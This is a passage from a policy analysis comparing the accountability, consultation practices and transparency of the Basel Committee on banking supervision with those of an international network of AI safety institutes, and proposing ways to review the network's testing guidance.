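Even then, the right to complain usually belongs to another state. Individuals can go to a human rights court in some regions, and investors may have access to arbitration, but a borrower who pays more because of a capital standard would have no obvious claim.

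### The same checks on the AI institutes

Evaluators can use the AI network's guidance directly, so there may be no domestic rule to comment on or challenge. Most of the remaining checks apply to the institutes individually.

#### Legislatures and auditors

Ministers created the American and British institutes without legislation. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary renamed the American institute and changed its priorities without a vote in Congress. British ministers had renamed theirs that February. A 2024 Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would have given the American institute a statutory basis, but it expired at the end of that Congress. The British government said in 2024 that it intended to legislate for its institute. The EU AI Office has a firmer legal basis because, although the Commission created it by a decision in January 2024, its powers come from the AI Act.

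Working under a minister makes an institute easier to direct and to question. The British science secretary answers to Parliament for the institute's work, and a select committee can call the institute's officials to give evidence. Congress controls NIST's budget, a form of leverage it lacks over the Federal Reserve. But a minister can also change an institute's purpose overnight, leaving legislators to review a decision already in effect.

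The recent legislation does little to close this gap. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits of AI developers, not of the governments that advise on testing. The Transparency in Banking Act would apply only to the Basel Committee's American members, and no comparable bill appears to exist for the AI network.

National auditors could use their existing powers to examine the institutes. The US Government Accountability Office can study a programme at NIST, Britain's National Audit Office can examine the science ministry, and the European Court of Auditors can review the Commission. None of them appears to have examined an institute's part in the network. The Basel audit suggests that they would learn a good deal about their own officials but much less about other members' officials. They would again have to find a standard for judging the AI network's conduct, because the network has no public charter.

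#### Freedom of information

A request for documents may be an outsider's most practical check on the network. Nine of the ten members are subject to a general law on access to official documents. The exception, Singapore, ran models in all three joint exercises. A journalist does not need every member to cooperate, because one institute may hold the minutes of a meeting or comments on a draft that all of them received.

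These laws have wide exemptions. British officials can withhold information if its release would be likely to harm relations with another state and the public interest favours secrecy. The EU must refuse access when disclosure would undermine international relations. Trade secrets and national security are also grounds for refusal, and they matter more for AI tests than for most government records.

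The American freedom-of-information exemption for internal deliberations applies only to documents that pass within or between agencies. In *Lucaj v. FBI* (2017), an appeals court held that it did not cover requests the Justice Department had sent to foreign governments, because those governments are not agencies. By that reasoning, the American institute could not use the exemption to withhold a draft it had sent to its British counterpart. It might have another ground for refusing, however, and other courts need not follow the decision.

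#### Courts and international law

A court would have little to review in 20 pages of voluntary advice, but that would change if the EU AI Office relied on the guidance in a case against a developer. The Court of Justice can review a fine under the AI Act and cancel, reduce or increase it. The developer could then argue that the test was unsound, whoever had recommended the method. A person harmed by an inadequate test would be in a weaker position, because they would struggle to show that the harm was due to the network's advice and not to the evaluator or the developer.

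The network also does not fit the International Law Commission's definition of an international organisation, but one of its members, the EU, does. The EU has international legal personality, so the AI Office's conduct counts as the EU's under the 2011 articles. The other nine governments are responsible for their institutes' conduct under the 2001 articles, at least when an institute is a state organ or exercises governmental authority.

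A breach is easier to imagine in the joint tests than in the guidance. Members of the World Trade Organization have a limited duty to protect certain confidential data that companies submit to governments. An institute that passed a developer's secrets to a foreign counterpart might raise a question under such rules, but one that recommended how to divide up test questions would not.

### The UN Dialogue and the World AI Cooperation Organization

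Two newer bodies give governments outside the AI network a place to discuss it. The UN General Assembly established the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and its scientific panel in August 2025, and the Dialogue first met in July 2026. All UN member states can take part, and companies, researchers and civil society also have a role.

The Dialogue is a forum for exchanging views and cannot demand an institute's documents, investigate a complaint or require an answer. Participants could still use it to put questions on the public record. An Indian official, for instance, might ask why the network tested models in Hindi without an Indian institute and then left multilingual testing out of its guidance. Grant and Keohane would call this reputational accountability, which works only if the institutes care what the audience thinks. The United States may not care much what the Dialogue's participants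 think. In September 2025 its representative told the Security Council that it rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

The World AI Cooperation Organization is more formal than the AI network. China, which is not a member of the network, proposed the organisation in July 2025 and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. In July 2026, governments signed an agreement to establish it. A founding agreement can provide things the AI network does not publicly have, such as a defined mandate, membership rules and legal personality. If this agreement gives the organisation international legal personality, the Commission's 2011 articles could apply to it.

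That would make the organisation easier to hold responsible, but would not give it authority over the AI network. A treaty creates no duties for states that do not join it, and the British institute would not have to answer questions from Shanghai. The organisation is more likely to become a competitor to the network. If it published its own advice on testing, governments could compare it with the network's and ask each body to explain the differences. Such competition can make regulators more responsive, as Stewart noted, but it might also leave evaluators with incompatible methods backed by rival groups of states.

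### Which checks work

Domestic checks on Basel worked best when national authorities still had a decision to make. Congress won concessions in 2003 because the accord was unfinished, and opponents stopped the 2023 proposal because American agencies still had to approve it. The audit uncovered a great deal but came too late to affect the negotiations. Judicial review also comes late and reaches only the domestic rule, and international law has offered people outside the Committee almost nothing.

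The AI network leaves legislators and the public with fewer such decisions. At present they can most easily question ministers, control budgets and request documents. These checks would be most useful before the members finish their next guidance, so legislators would need to know what their institute is drafting. Courts could become involved later if a regulator relies on the guidance against a developer. None of this gives people in non-member countries a right to an answer, though they can criticise the network at the UN or try to persuade a member to take up their case.

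## Who gains influence when consultation is opened?

Anyone can answer an open consultation, but a useful letter on bank capital takes specialist staff and weeks of work. A large bank also gains far more from a small change to a formula than any single borrower does. Reformers hope that open procedures will bring neglected groups to officials' attention, while sceptics expect them to give organised industries another way to lobby. Researchers have tested both expectations in banking by counting letters, tracing lobbying campaigns and using leaked accounts of closed negotiations. Their results are easier to reconcile if one separates who writes, whose advice regulators follow, and whether the final rule is any better.

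### Who writes

Barr and Miller counted more than 200 letters on the Basel Committee's first proposal for Basel II in 1999, and 259, 187 and 52 in later rounds. Most came from large banks. Community groups mostly wrote to the American agencies instead, perhaps because they knew those regulators and because the rule would apply where they lived.

For the final parts of Basel III, GAO counted about 750 letters on 13 consultative documents, an average of about 57 each. The lower average does not necessarily mean less interest, because the Committee now consulted on each reform separately. About 18% of the letters came from the United States. That share ranged from about 13% on operational risk to 38% on the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets, regardless of their risk. GAO's published totals group the letters by country but not by type of author, so they do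 not show how many came from banks.

*Who Mobilizes?* (Pagliari and Young, 2012) classifies thousands of letters sent to 58 regulatory bodies from 1997 to 2012 by who wrote them. The data are mostly American but also cover Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom, the European Commission and international bodies such as the Basel Committee. Businesses wrote 87% of the letters on financial regulation, NGOs 6.7% and consumer groups 1.2%. The table gives each group's percentage of letters and splits the finance figures at September 2008.

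| Author | Finance, before the crisis | Finance, after the crisis | Agriculture | Energy | Telecoms | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 91.6 | 84.9 | 78.7 | 84.8 | 93.1 | 77.9 |
| NGOs | 2.3 | 8.8 | 14.2 | 9.1 | 3.5 | 10.8 |
| Research institutions | 4.4 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 9.1 |
| Consumer groups | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Trade unions | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

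NGOs' share nearly quadrupled after the crisis, but consumer groups' share fell by about a third. Pagliari and Young conclude that groups outside business participate less in financial consultations than in those of other sectors. Their figures only partly support this, since businesses dominated telecoms consultations even more and energy consultations almost as much. Heavy business participation seems to be normal in technical regulation rather than peculiar to banking.

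Consultations on finance drew letters from an unusually wide range of businesses. Only 45% of the business letters came from firms that the proposed rule would regulate, compared with 65 to 84% in the other sectors. Another 30% came from other financial firms and 25% from companies outside finance, whose share rose from 18% before the crisis to 29% after it.

Pagliari and Young doubt that manufacturers act as a check on banks, even though manufacturers suffer when banks fail. Companies want cheap credit, and banks encourage them to see stricter rules as a threat to it. Before the publication of Basel III, the Institute of International Finance, which represents large international banks, put the cost to the wider economy at up to eight times the Basel Committee's estimate. Derivatives dealers warned that new American rules could cost companies as much as $1 trillion in extra requirements.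 Many different kinds of respondents may therefore make the same argument.

### Whose objections regulators take up

Large banks also reach regulators in ways that don't show up in a count of letters. The Basel Committee estimates the effects of its proposals from data that banks volunteer. GAO found five meetings between the Committee and industry in 2014–2016, besides those American agencies held at home. Banks' practical knowledge can also shape a standard. In 2014 the Committee proposed a new way to calculate market risk, which became part of the final text. Federal Reserve officials told GAO that American firms considered this method less burdensome than the 2013 proposal because they already used similar ones in their stress tests.

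Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues (2022), in *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, tried to measure influence inside the Committee. They asked whether regulators side with their country's largest banks, its "national champions", although members are supposed to promote global financial stability and not solely national interests. The Committee publishes neither its minutes nor its members' positions, but the trade publication Risk.net reported many of these positions, probably because people in the working groups leaked them. Haselmann and colleagues added information from parliamentary documents, testimony and the press. They call the result voting records, but the Committee does not vote, so the data are reported negotiating positions.

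The data cover 30 proposals, eight from Basel II and 22 from Basel III. They include the regulators of the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France and Japan, plus the EU for Basel III, which makes 172 regulator-proposal pairs. For each pair, Haselmann and colleagues recorded whether the regulator opposed the proposal. They took the champion's view from its consultation letter and scored it on a five-point scale from strong opposition to strong support.

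| Position of the national champion | Regulator opposed the proposal | Regulator did not oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed it more than foreign champions did | 28 | 8 |
| Opposed it as much as foreign champions did | 8 | 75 |
| Did not oppose it | 0 | 53 |

No regulator opposed a proposal that its own champion bank had accepted. But when champions objected, regulators did not join them in 83 of 119 cases, or about 70%. Regulators mostly joined an objection when a rule threatened their own bank more than its foreign rivals. This pattern suggests that regulators were concerned with competitiveness, because a rule that all large banks dislike equally leaves none of them at a disadvantage.

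The main statistical test compares regulators' positions on the same proposal. It controls for differences between countries that affect every proposal, such as a generally combative regulator, and differences between proposals that affect every country, such as a badly drafted text. With these controls, each one-point increase in the champion's opposition raised the probability that its regulator would oppose the proposal by about 30 percentage points. The effect was 45 points on proposals that divided the champions, but on the others it was small and could have been due to chance.

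Smaller banks had no separate effect once the test included the champions' positions. The two groups often wanted the same thing, so the data cannot fully separate their effects. But the result fits Quaglia's account, in which small banks have little access in Basel and lobby at home instead.

#### What the leaked positions can show

The comparison does not rule out a common cause. A French bank and a French supervisor may both oppose a rule because it suits French banking badly, without either influencing the other. Haselmann and colleagues therefore also analysed about 1,500 speeches that regulators gave between 2009 and 2016. They used software to sort the sentences by subject and a word list to measure how positive or negative the passages on regulation were.

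A given regulator tended to speak less favourably about regulation when the home champion opposed the proposals under consultation. The regulator's tone on other economic subjects did not change, so a general shift in mood is an unlikely explanation. The effect was modest, with a one-standard-deviation change in the champion's position associated with a change of 2.5 to 2.9 percentage points in the probability of a favourable speech. When champions disagreed with one another, the link was stronger for regulators who had worked at a large bank for more than five years.

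Andreas Dombret, who was responsible for banking supervision at Germany's central bank, changed his position on output floors, which limit banks' own models. In October 2015 he called them a reasonable approach, but thirteen months later he did not want the negotiators to introduce one. The change matches the interests of large German banks, but Dombret may also have learned more about what a floor would do.

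Hoshi (2023), in *Comments on "The Political Economy of Financial Regulation"*, presents information as the main alternative to capture in explaining why regulators and banks agree. Nobody knows a proposal's exact effects in advance, and consultation exists partly to find them out. A regulator and a bank in the same country may see similar information and independently reach the same conclusion. Haselmann and colleagues have evidence against a purely public-spirited explanation, because regulators followed national champions just as closely in countries where small banks hold a larger share of the market. This does not exclude Hoshi's explanation, since a regulator may learn more from the bank with the best data.

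The coding has weaknesses too. Haselmann and colleagues recorded a regulator as not opposing a proposal if they found no report of its position. Journalists who write for the banking industry may be more likely to report a dispute when a large bank has a stake in it, which would exaggerate the link. People who leak a position may also want to embarrass a rival or impress a bank at home.

Koetter (2021), in *Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, raised a further problem in comments on an earlier draft of the study. Members had already negotiated before the Committee published a proposal, and outsiders could not observe those talks. If a champion persuaded its regulator to keep an idea out of the proposal, the data would not show it. Koetter also thought that 30 proposals were too few to support some of the stronger conclusions. The study remains the best available look inside the negotiations,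 but it is a working paper, which Haselmann and colleagues were still presenting in May 2023. Its evidence of a strong association between champions' objections and regulators' opposition is better than its evidence of what causes that association.

#### Access without influence

The evidence on Basel II is more mixed. *Transnational regulatory capture?* (Young 2012) used archives and interviews with participants to trace the lobbying, and found that private groups had unprecedented access to regulators but did not always gain influence from it. Young's earlier doctoral thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010), compared lobbying campaigns at the international level and in five countries. It found that conflict among businesses strongly affected whether a campaign succeeded, and that no single condition guaranteed success. Commain's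 (2022) dissertation on Basel III also found that lobbying failed where favourable circumstances were absent.

Goldbach's *Asymmetric Influence in Global Banking Regulation* (2015) counted whose proposals ended up in Basel II. Transnational banks got their way on 17 proposals and lost on 26, American regulators won 18 and lost 18, and the Basel Committee won 28 and lost 17. As in Feldman's counts, minor and major points weigh the same, and banks may ask for more than they expect to get, so their 40% success rate does not mean that they were weak. Goldbach himself sees capture working through two kinds of coalition, one between politicians and firms from the same country and the other between regulators and firms that operate across borders.

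These findings are compatible with those of Haselmann and colleagues. In both, regulators often resisted banks, and divisions among businesses mattered. Large banks seem to have succeeded most when they could present a proposal as a threat to their own country's position, and less when they merely disliked it.

### Does consultation make the rule better?

Haselmann and colleagues found that the Basel Committee diluted, delayed or dropped 11 of its 30 proposals. Disagreement among national champions raised the probability of such an outcome by 86 percentage points. Champions disagreed on eight proposals, which implies that all eight were among the 11, along with three of the other 22. A consensus rule gives any determined member a chance to block a text, so one bank's objection can matter a great deal if its regulator adopts it.

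Whether this made the standards worse depends on how good the proposals were. Hoshi asks whether some of the "watering down" corrected flaws in them. An output floor, for example, guards against banks manipulating their own models, but can encourage banks to choose the riskiest assets within each category. A uniform rule may also push banks everywhere towards the same business model and make them more likely to fail together. On this view, the consensus requirement protects useful differences between banking systems and gives members a reason to carry out what they agree to.

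Haselmann and colleagues count the market risk reform among the proposals that members weakened or delayed after American and British resistance. A 2015 study described by GAO found that capital charges under the proposed standard method were nearly nine times as high as those under banks' own models. The Committee then adjusted its proposal. The change may have been a correction to a formula that produced absurd results, a concession to banks whose models understated their risks, or some of both.

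Young found that private influence sometimes made Basel II stricter. A bank might lobby for stricter rules if it already faces them at home and wants its competitors to face them too. But Lall (2009) argues that Basel II contributed to the financial crisis and attributes its failure to regulatory capture. In their review *Bank Lobbying*, Igan and Lambert (2019) also find the evidence broadly consistent with capture.

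An OECD working paper, *The political economy of the G20 agenda on financial regulation*, finds that countries with large banking sectors and globally important banks had a better record of implementing the G20's financial reforms. This is some evidence against the view that such banks control their regulators, since one might then expect a worse record. However, a country can more easily implement a standard faithfully if its banks have already helped to remove the parts they could not accept.

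None of this research can show how safe the banking system would have been under the original drafts. Koetter raised this problem with the conclusion that the Basel process might not produce the best outcomes, noting that it is unclear what the alternative would have been. There is good evidence that businesses write most of the letters, and fairly good evidence that large banks' objections affect negotiations. The evidence on whether consultation leaves the public better or worse off is much weaker.

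### More seats or more letters?

In 2009 the Basel Committee admitted the G20's emerging economies, including Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa. In principle, membership gave them more influence than any right to comment could, because members help set the agenda and can withhold consent.

The effect of enlargement on the standards is harder to establish. Most of the Basel III proposals that Haselmann and colleagues studied date from after the enlargement, and disagreements among the established powers still predict which proposals the Committee weakened. They infer that other countries may have to accept rules that suit large banks in the most influential countries. But they did not code the new members' positions, so they could not have detected a case in which India or Brazil had changed a standard, and the study is not evidence that enlargement failed.

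A shortage of specialist staff probably limits new members' influence. GAO found American experts in every major working group for the final Basel III standards, where members did most of the technical drafting. The groups met at least quarterly for years, and American agencies ran their own analyses between meetings. A supervisory agency with only a few specialists could attend the main Committee but not follow every formula through the working groups.

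The Financial Stability Board (FSB) widened participation through six regional consultative groups, which bring officials from about 70 other jurisdictions together with its members. These officials can discuss the FSB's plans before they are final, and earlier than they could in a public consultation. They do not sit in the plenary, which makes the decisions, and there seems to be no published measure of how often their views have changed a decision. Because the groups consist of officials, they include more governments but not consumers or borrowers.

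### Who has commented on AI evaluation

The AI network's guidance relies on an American draft, NIST AI 800-2, and the consultation on that draft was the closest thing to a public consultation on the guidance. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, anyone could email comments until 31 March 2026. CAISI, the American AI institute, did not plan to publish the comments, although NIST warned that they could be subject to disclosure. Outsiders therefore know only about commenters who published their own letters.

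In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), 18 civil society organisations praised the effort to make evaluations more valid and reproducible. According to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the letter, the coalition asked for civil rights principles to be explicit requirements and for benchmarks designed for particular fields, such as housing and lending. Academic researchers also sent comments, urging NIST to test a model's reliability as well as its accuracy. AI developers may well have written too, but nobody outside NIST can count their letters or compare them with the others.

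NIST has been more open in other consultations. According to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), people could comment through a public docket on a draft about the misuse of AI models. When it opened a consultation on another testing framework in August 2026, NIST (2026) said it might release the comments. The Technology Policy Institute (2026), a think tank, was able to summarise the filings from a consultation on the security of AI agents. Common requests included limits on what an agent can access, monitoring while it runs and closer human oversight of riskier uses. A similar summary for NIST AI 800-2 would show whether civil rights groups were alone in their concerns.

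The civil society letter went to NIST, not the network, but the network's *Best Practice* document touches on the same subject. It uses a hiring tool to show how an evaluator's aims affect a test. A firm might care most about not missing strong candidates or about filtering out weak ones, and the document treats this choice as a matter of business objectives. A civil rights group would probably also want to know whether the tool wrongly rejects qualified people from one group more often than from another. That would be a different measurement, and the applicants who need it are neither the evaluator nor its client.

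Attendance at the network's meetings is hard to analyse without guest lists, but when groups attended may matter more than how many did. NIST reports that industry and "other technical organizations" were at the San Diego meeting while members were still identifying best practices. After the founding meeting, civil society groups are not mentioned until the UK AI Security Institute's account of the Seoul meeting, when the document was already complete.

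Korea's AI institute helped to organise a separate conference in Seoul that July, the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Seoul Forum on AI Safety & Security (SFASS)*. The event listing named Microsoft, Google and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, among the partners. This does not show that the same organisations attended the network's meeting, but the network could easily publish a similar list.

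### Are AI developers like national champions?

AI developers may be comparable to banks because a few companies build most of the leading models, and governments regard them as national assets. CAISI, which openly promotes American interests in the network, says that it works "in close concert with industry". NIST says that its draft guide reflects CAISI's experience of evaluating models with leading American AI organisations. Koetter's objection applies here too, since the developers' experience may have influenced the text before anyone else could comment.

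Regulators may depend on industry even more in AI than in banking. Bank supervisors can require banks to hand over their records, but most AI institutes have no such power and test unreleased models only if developers agree. An institute might fear losing that access if it recommended tests that developers didn't want, although a developer that withdrew access might damage its reputation with governments and customers.

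The incentives also differ in other ways. Haselmann and colleagues found the strongest effect when a rule divided the national champions of several countries. In the AI network, the American institute represents the country where most of the leading developers outside China are based. France has Mistral, but most members have no comparably important company and mainly use foreign models, so they may want more demanding tests than the developers do. Bankers also knew that a higher capital requirement would cost them money, whereas a developer may welcome common testing methods because they make its product easier to sell. Developers who do object could prefer tests on which their own models score well.

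Nobody can yet run the equivalent of the Basel study on the network, because it would require a first draft, the developers' comments and the institutes' positions, and the members have published none of these. The American draft can partly substitute for the network's draft, but without the developers' comments, nobody can tell whether a change between it and the network's guidance came from a developer, another institute or the drafters' own second thoughts. Both the claim that AI developers steer the guidance and the claim that they do not are plausible but, for now, untested.

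### Helping others to take part

Pagliari and Young suggest several ways to make consultation less one-sided. Governments could subsidise existing consumer groups or set up an independent agency to represent them. Regulators could give outsiders access to their data, analyses and draft texts, so that manufacturers and consumers do not have to rely on what banks tell them. Independent experts could estimate the cost of a rule, which would make it harder for an industry to exaggerate that cost.

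Money alone may not be enough. The trust fund for the Codex Alimentarius Commission brought new countries to its meetings, but older members were reluctant to reopen existing standards. Funding therefore needs to come early, while the subject and scope of a text are still undecided. It also has to cover more than travel, because a group that wants to challenge a method for testing AI may need to run it on several models, check the scores by hand and perhaps translate the questions.

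The AI network's members could offer small grants for this work before they finish their guidance on agents. Fair housing groups could test whether a method detects discrimination in lending, and researchers in India could check the automated judges that did badly in Hindi and Telugu in the third joint exercise. Governments should preferably provide the money, because groups that depend on developers may hesitate to criticise them. Someone would still have to choose the recipients, and governments of developing countries might object if most were NGOs from rich countries. Regional groups on the FSB's model would let those governments speak for themselves, but the governments would not represent their critics at home.

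Publishing the letters and the guest lists would cost much less, and it would let outsiders check whether the text moved towards the views of the people who wrote most often or met the drafters most. But the number of letters should not decide the outcome, because an industry can send fifty versions of the same objection, while the only letter about a language or a group of patients may identify a fault that nobody else noticed.

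## Could AI evaluators give reasons, publish records and accept review?

Organisations that test AI models have reasons for secrecy that bank supervisors lack. A published test can show someone how to carry out a cyberattack, and a developer can train a model on published questions, which makes the test a poor measure of the model. Publishing a network's guest lists, draft advice or the letters it receives doesn't normally create either danger. But officials who are used to keeping tests secret may keep their own decisions secret too.

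### What the network could publish

In July 2026, Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, which houses the Canadian institute, addressed the secrecy of individual tests in *What information should AI evaluators share?* ISED recommends transparency by default, with exceptions for dangerous datasets, methods of getting around a model's safeguards, and questions that could end up in training data. An evaluator that withholds a dataset on weapons, for example, should still explain how it built and checked the data. ISED also says that the public needs enough detail to understand a result, trusted institutions can see more under suitable controls, and developers may need a full account of a weakness to fix it.

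ISED wrote this advice for evaluators who report on tests. The table applies the same reasoning to the network's own papers.

| Material | Who could see it | What members might remove |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate, membership rules and guest lists | Everyone | Usually nothing |
| Agendas | Everyone | Plans to test an unreleased model |
| Drafts, comments and replies | Everyone | Trade secrets or a working attack method |
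| Dissents by member institutes | Everyone | Names of individual officials |
| Methods of joint tests | Everyone | Details that would reveal an attack technique |
| Dangerous questions and jailbreaks | Members and the developers concerned | The public would get only a general description |

Once the danger has passed, members could also restore the material they removed. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes a similar rule for evaluators who work inside AI companies. These evaluators would publish their findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process that protected only critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property. The signatories also want evaluators to be free to say where they disagree with one another.

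ISED's advice strengthens the case for published membership rules. ISED names the network's members among the institutions that could receive details of jailbreaks, and considers them well suited to holding test questions that developers should not see. If evaluators follow this advice, admission to the network will partly determine which governments get dangerous information, and an excluded government could reasonably ask for the admission criteria. ISED also wants evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, which the network's drafters could do by listing their institutes' agreements with AI companies.

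### How publicity changes a debate

Discussions are harder to publish than drafts. The Basel Committee keeps its deliberations confidential and announces the results. For example, it reported after a June 2019 meeting that members had agreed on a limited change to the leverage ratio, but it did not say who had argued for or against the change (Basel Committee, 2019).

The best evidence on what happens when such discussions become public comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. In 1993 its chair, Alan Greenspan, told Congress that members would stop trying out half-formed ideas if they expected to see them in print, and that the public record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". That October he revealed that staff had kept transcripts of past meetings, although members had believed that staff erased the tapes. The Federal Reserve soon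 agreed to publish the old transcripts, and to publish all future ones after a five-year delay.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software to compare what members said before and after they knew about the transcripts. Meetings became more scripted and quantitative, and members interacted less. The economy was also changing and could have caused these shifts, so Hansen and colleagues also compared newer members with experienced ones, who had less need to establish a reputation.

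Newer members responded by using more numbers and covering a wider range of topics in the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare in advance. In the less scripted policy debate that followed, they interjected less, kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language. They seem to have prepared better and challenged their colleagues less.

To weigh these effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how far members' choice of topics influenced what others talked about. Newer members became more influential after 1993, especially with Greenspan, which suggests that better preparation helped at least as much as conformity harmed. Influence is a useful measure of whether members had something worth saying, but it does not show that the committee set better interest rates.

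Calomiris (2020) is more critical of how the committee handles disagreement. By his figures, the Fed's governors cast 204 of the 373 dissenting votes from 1957 to 1993, but only 4 of the 76 from 1994 to 2013. The presidents of the regional reserve banks cast the rest. He thinks members settle embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. The change may have had causes other than the transcripts, but it suggests that even a complete record of a meeting may leave out important disagreements.

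For the AI network, this evidence favours publishing a summary rather than a transcript. A transcript would expose individual officials, who might then speak mainly to satisfy their ministers, and if released after five years it would come too late to help anyone comment on testing advice. A summary published within a month could set out the options, the arguments for each and the name of any institute that wanted its disagreement on record. The UK AI Security Institute did part of this in February 2026, when it reported that participants had not agreed on how flexible report templates should be, but it did not describe the competing positions.

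### What a useful statement of reasons contains

AI evaluators already give reasons for many of their technical choices. In the network's *Best Practice*, members advise evaluators to record what they changed in a test, why, and how this affected the results. They also call it best practice to document and approve the approach before collecting data. The network's drafters could keep a similar record of their own decisions.

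In a useful statement of reasons, the drafters identify the decision and the main alternatives, explain what evidence favoured their choice and answer the strongest objection. They should also say what would change their minds, because otherwise an outsider cannot easily tell whether new evidence ought to reopen the question.

The Financial Stability Board's evaluation of securitisation rules offers AI evaluators both good and bad examples. Regulators introduced the rules after the 2008 crisis to govern securitisation, the bundling of loans into securities that investors can buy. The FSB published preliminary findings in July 2024, took comments for two months and held an online workshop. It posted the non-confidential responses, nearly all of them from industry bodies (FSB, 2024). The FSB's *Evaluation of the effects of securitisation reforms* (2025) summarises the 16 responses by subject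 and lists the changes that followed.

Some of these replies are specific enough for a reader to follow a point from the comment to the final text. Several respondents argued that securities banks had kept for themselves should not count towards the size of the market, so the FSB reported them separately where it had the data. Others disputed whether managers of collateralised loan obligations, which are bundles of corporate loans, should have to keep part of the risk. The FSB added an analysis of what happened after an American court ended that requirement for many managers in 2018.

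Elsewhere the replies are formulaic. The FSB says six times in six pages that respondents provided no evidence. That is a fair answer to a bank lobby with plenty of data, but it would be harsh to a small group that had noticed a problem and could not afford to measure it. The FSB also answered some objections to the scope of its work by restating the scope. The IACPM (2024), an association of credit portfolio managers, was disappointed that the FSB had chosen to study so few products and policies. When other respondents criticised the capital formula for banks' securitisation holdings, the FSB replied that the formula was outside the evaluation, without explaining why.

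Replies such as "outside the scope", "no consensus" and "more research is needed" can all be true, but each could be given to almost any comment. Feldman found the same weakness in American bank rules that cited the Basel accord without further argument. One safeguard would be to have someone who did not write the draft check whether each reply addresses the specific objection.

### Four ways to review guidance

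#### A complaints panel

The World Bank's Inspection Panel and the UN ombudsperson hear from people who say that a project or listing has harmed them. Advice on measurement seldom harms anyone so directly, and people harmed by a poor test would struggle to trace the harm to the network, just as they would in court. An evaluator that lost a contract because it used a different method could make a stronger case, but only if the client had relied on the network's document.

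A complaint that the guidance contains a mistake would be much easier to handle. For example, someone could object that the network's rule of thumb leaves too few questions for the final score, since an evaluator with 100 questions would keep only 20 to 30 of them. ISED calculates that a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly could plausibly have a success rate of 74% to 89% on similar questions. With 21 correct answers out of 25, the plausible range would be about 65% to 94%, which is too wide to separate many competing models.

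The network could reply that it also advises evaluators, in the same document, to consider the absolute number of questions. Even so, the complainant would have identified a passage, a consequence and a possible correction without having to prove an injury. A suitable remedy would be for the network to answer publicly within a fixed time and correct the text if the complaint was right. Compensation would make little sense because the advice is voluntary.

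#### An independent evaluation office

The International Monetary Fund created its Independent Evaluation Office (IEO) in 2001 to examine the Fund's policies and activities. The office works independently of management and staff and at arm's length from the Fund's Executive Board, which represents member governments. It has its own budget, and its director chooses what to evaluate. It cannot overturn a decision, but if the Board endorses a recommendation, management draws up a plan to carry it out.

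*Managing Risks through Transparent Accountability* (García-Silva, Sembene and Jin, 2024), an external review of the office, found that it had a reputation for rigour. But its full evaluations took 18 to 24 months and its short ones 9 to 12. The office must also avoid interfering with current operations, and a broad reading of that rule could postpone an evaluation of almost any difficult case. But it examined the Fund's response to Covid-19 while the pandemic was still affecting the economy, and the review recommended more early work of this kind.

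They also found that the office itself gave few reasons. No written record explained why the director had chosen some topics and rejected others. About 60% of the IMF staff who answered a survey considered the office independent or very independent, down roughly 20 percentage points from 2017. Only 10 to 15% of those asked took part in the surveys. According to the IEO's *Progress Report to the IMFC* (2025), the office's first evaluation policy includes recommendations from García-Silva and colleagues. In November 2025 the IEO (2025) published a list of possible topics with a preliminary rationale, focus and timing for each.

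Follow-up has been slow. The IMF's *Fifteenth Periodic Monitoring Report on the Status of Management Implementation Plans* (2025) records that staff completed 24 of 48 outstanding actions (50%) in a year, compared with an average of 35% a year over the previous seven rounds. Of the remaining 24, 16 were overdue. One of the plans dated from an evaluation in 2013. The monitors checked only whether staff had carried out the actions, not whether the actions had solved the problems.

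Outsiders can still use the evaluations. Bretton Woods Project, a group that monitors the Fund, reports in *IEO's fiscal policy evaluation highlights serious flaws in IMF surveillance* (2026) that a December 2025 evaluation confirmed many criticisms from civil society. The group's *New Independent Evaluation Office report calls for stronger integration of climate* (2026) reports that campaigners thought the recommendations of a later evaluation on climate fell short of its findings, but planned to use the findings in the Fund's next policy reviews.

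A permanent office would be too large for what the AI network produces, and because the network has no board, the office would have nobody obvious to report to. The panels that review the IEO are a more realistic model. Four have reported since 2006, each with three outside members who interviewed officials and disbanded after reporting. A similar panel could examine the AI network every two or three years if the network's members gave it access to their papers and promised to answer it in public.

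#### Peer review

Members of the AI network have the skills to check one another's work, as the 2024 pilot showed. They could use similar exercises to find out whether each institute follows the network's guidance.

Experience in finance suggests that such reviews have limits, even judged by their own aims. The FSB and other standard-setters monitor how members carry out agreed reforms, yet A&O Shearman's *FSB issues letter and G20 implementation monitoring review interim report* notes that implementation remained incomplete in 2025. The FSB (2026) also acknowledged a slowdown. According to the FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms*, a small group from the FSB's own decision-making body, led by a former chair, Randal Quarles, examined the problem. The group's members know the system well but have an obvious stake in how it looks.

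Like the Basel Committee's peer reviews, such checks would also not examine the content of the guidance. Checking that ten institutes keep full logs would not show whether the network should have covered agents. Members could partly correct this by adding an evaluator from India or Brazil to the review team and letting that person publish a separate opinion.

#### Re-examination on a fixed date

A network can also promise to review its own decisions. The FSB's *Evaluations* lists studies of how reforms affected derivatives, infrastructure finance, loans to smaller businesses, banks that were "too big to fail" and securitisation.

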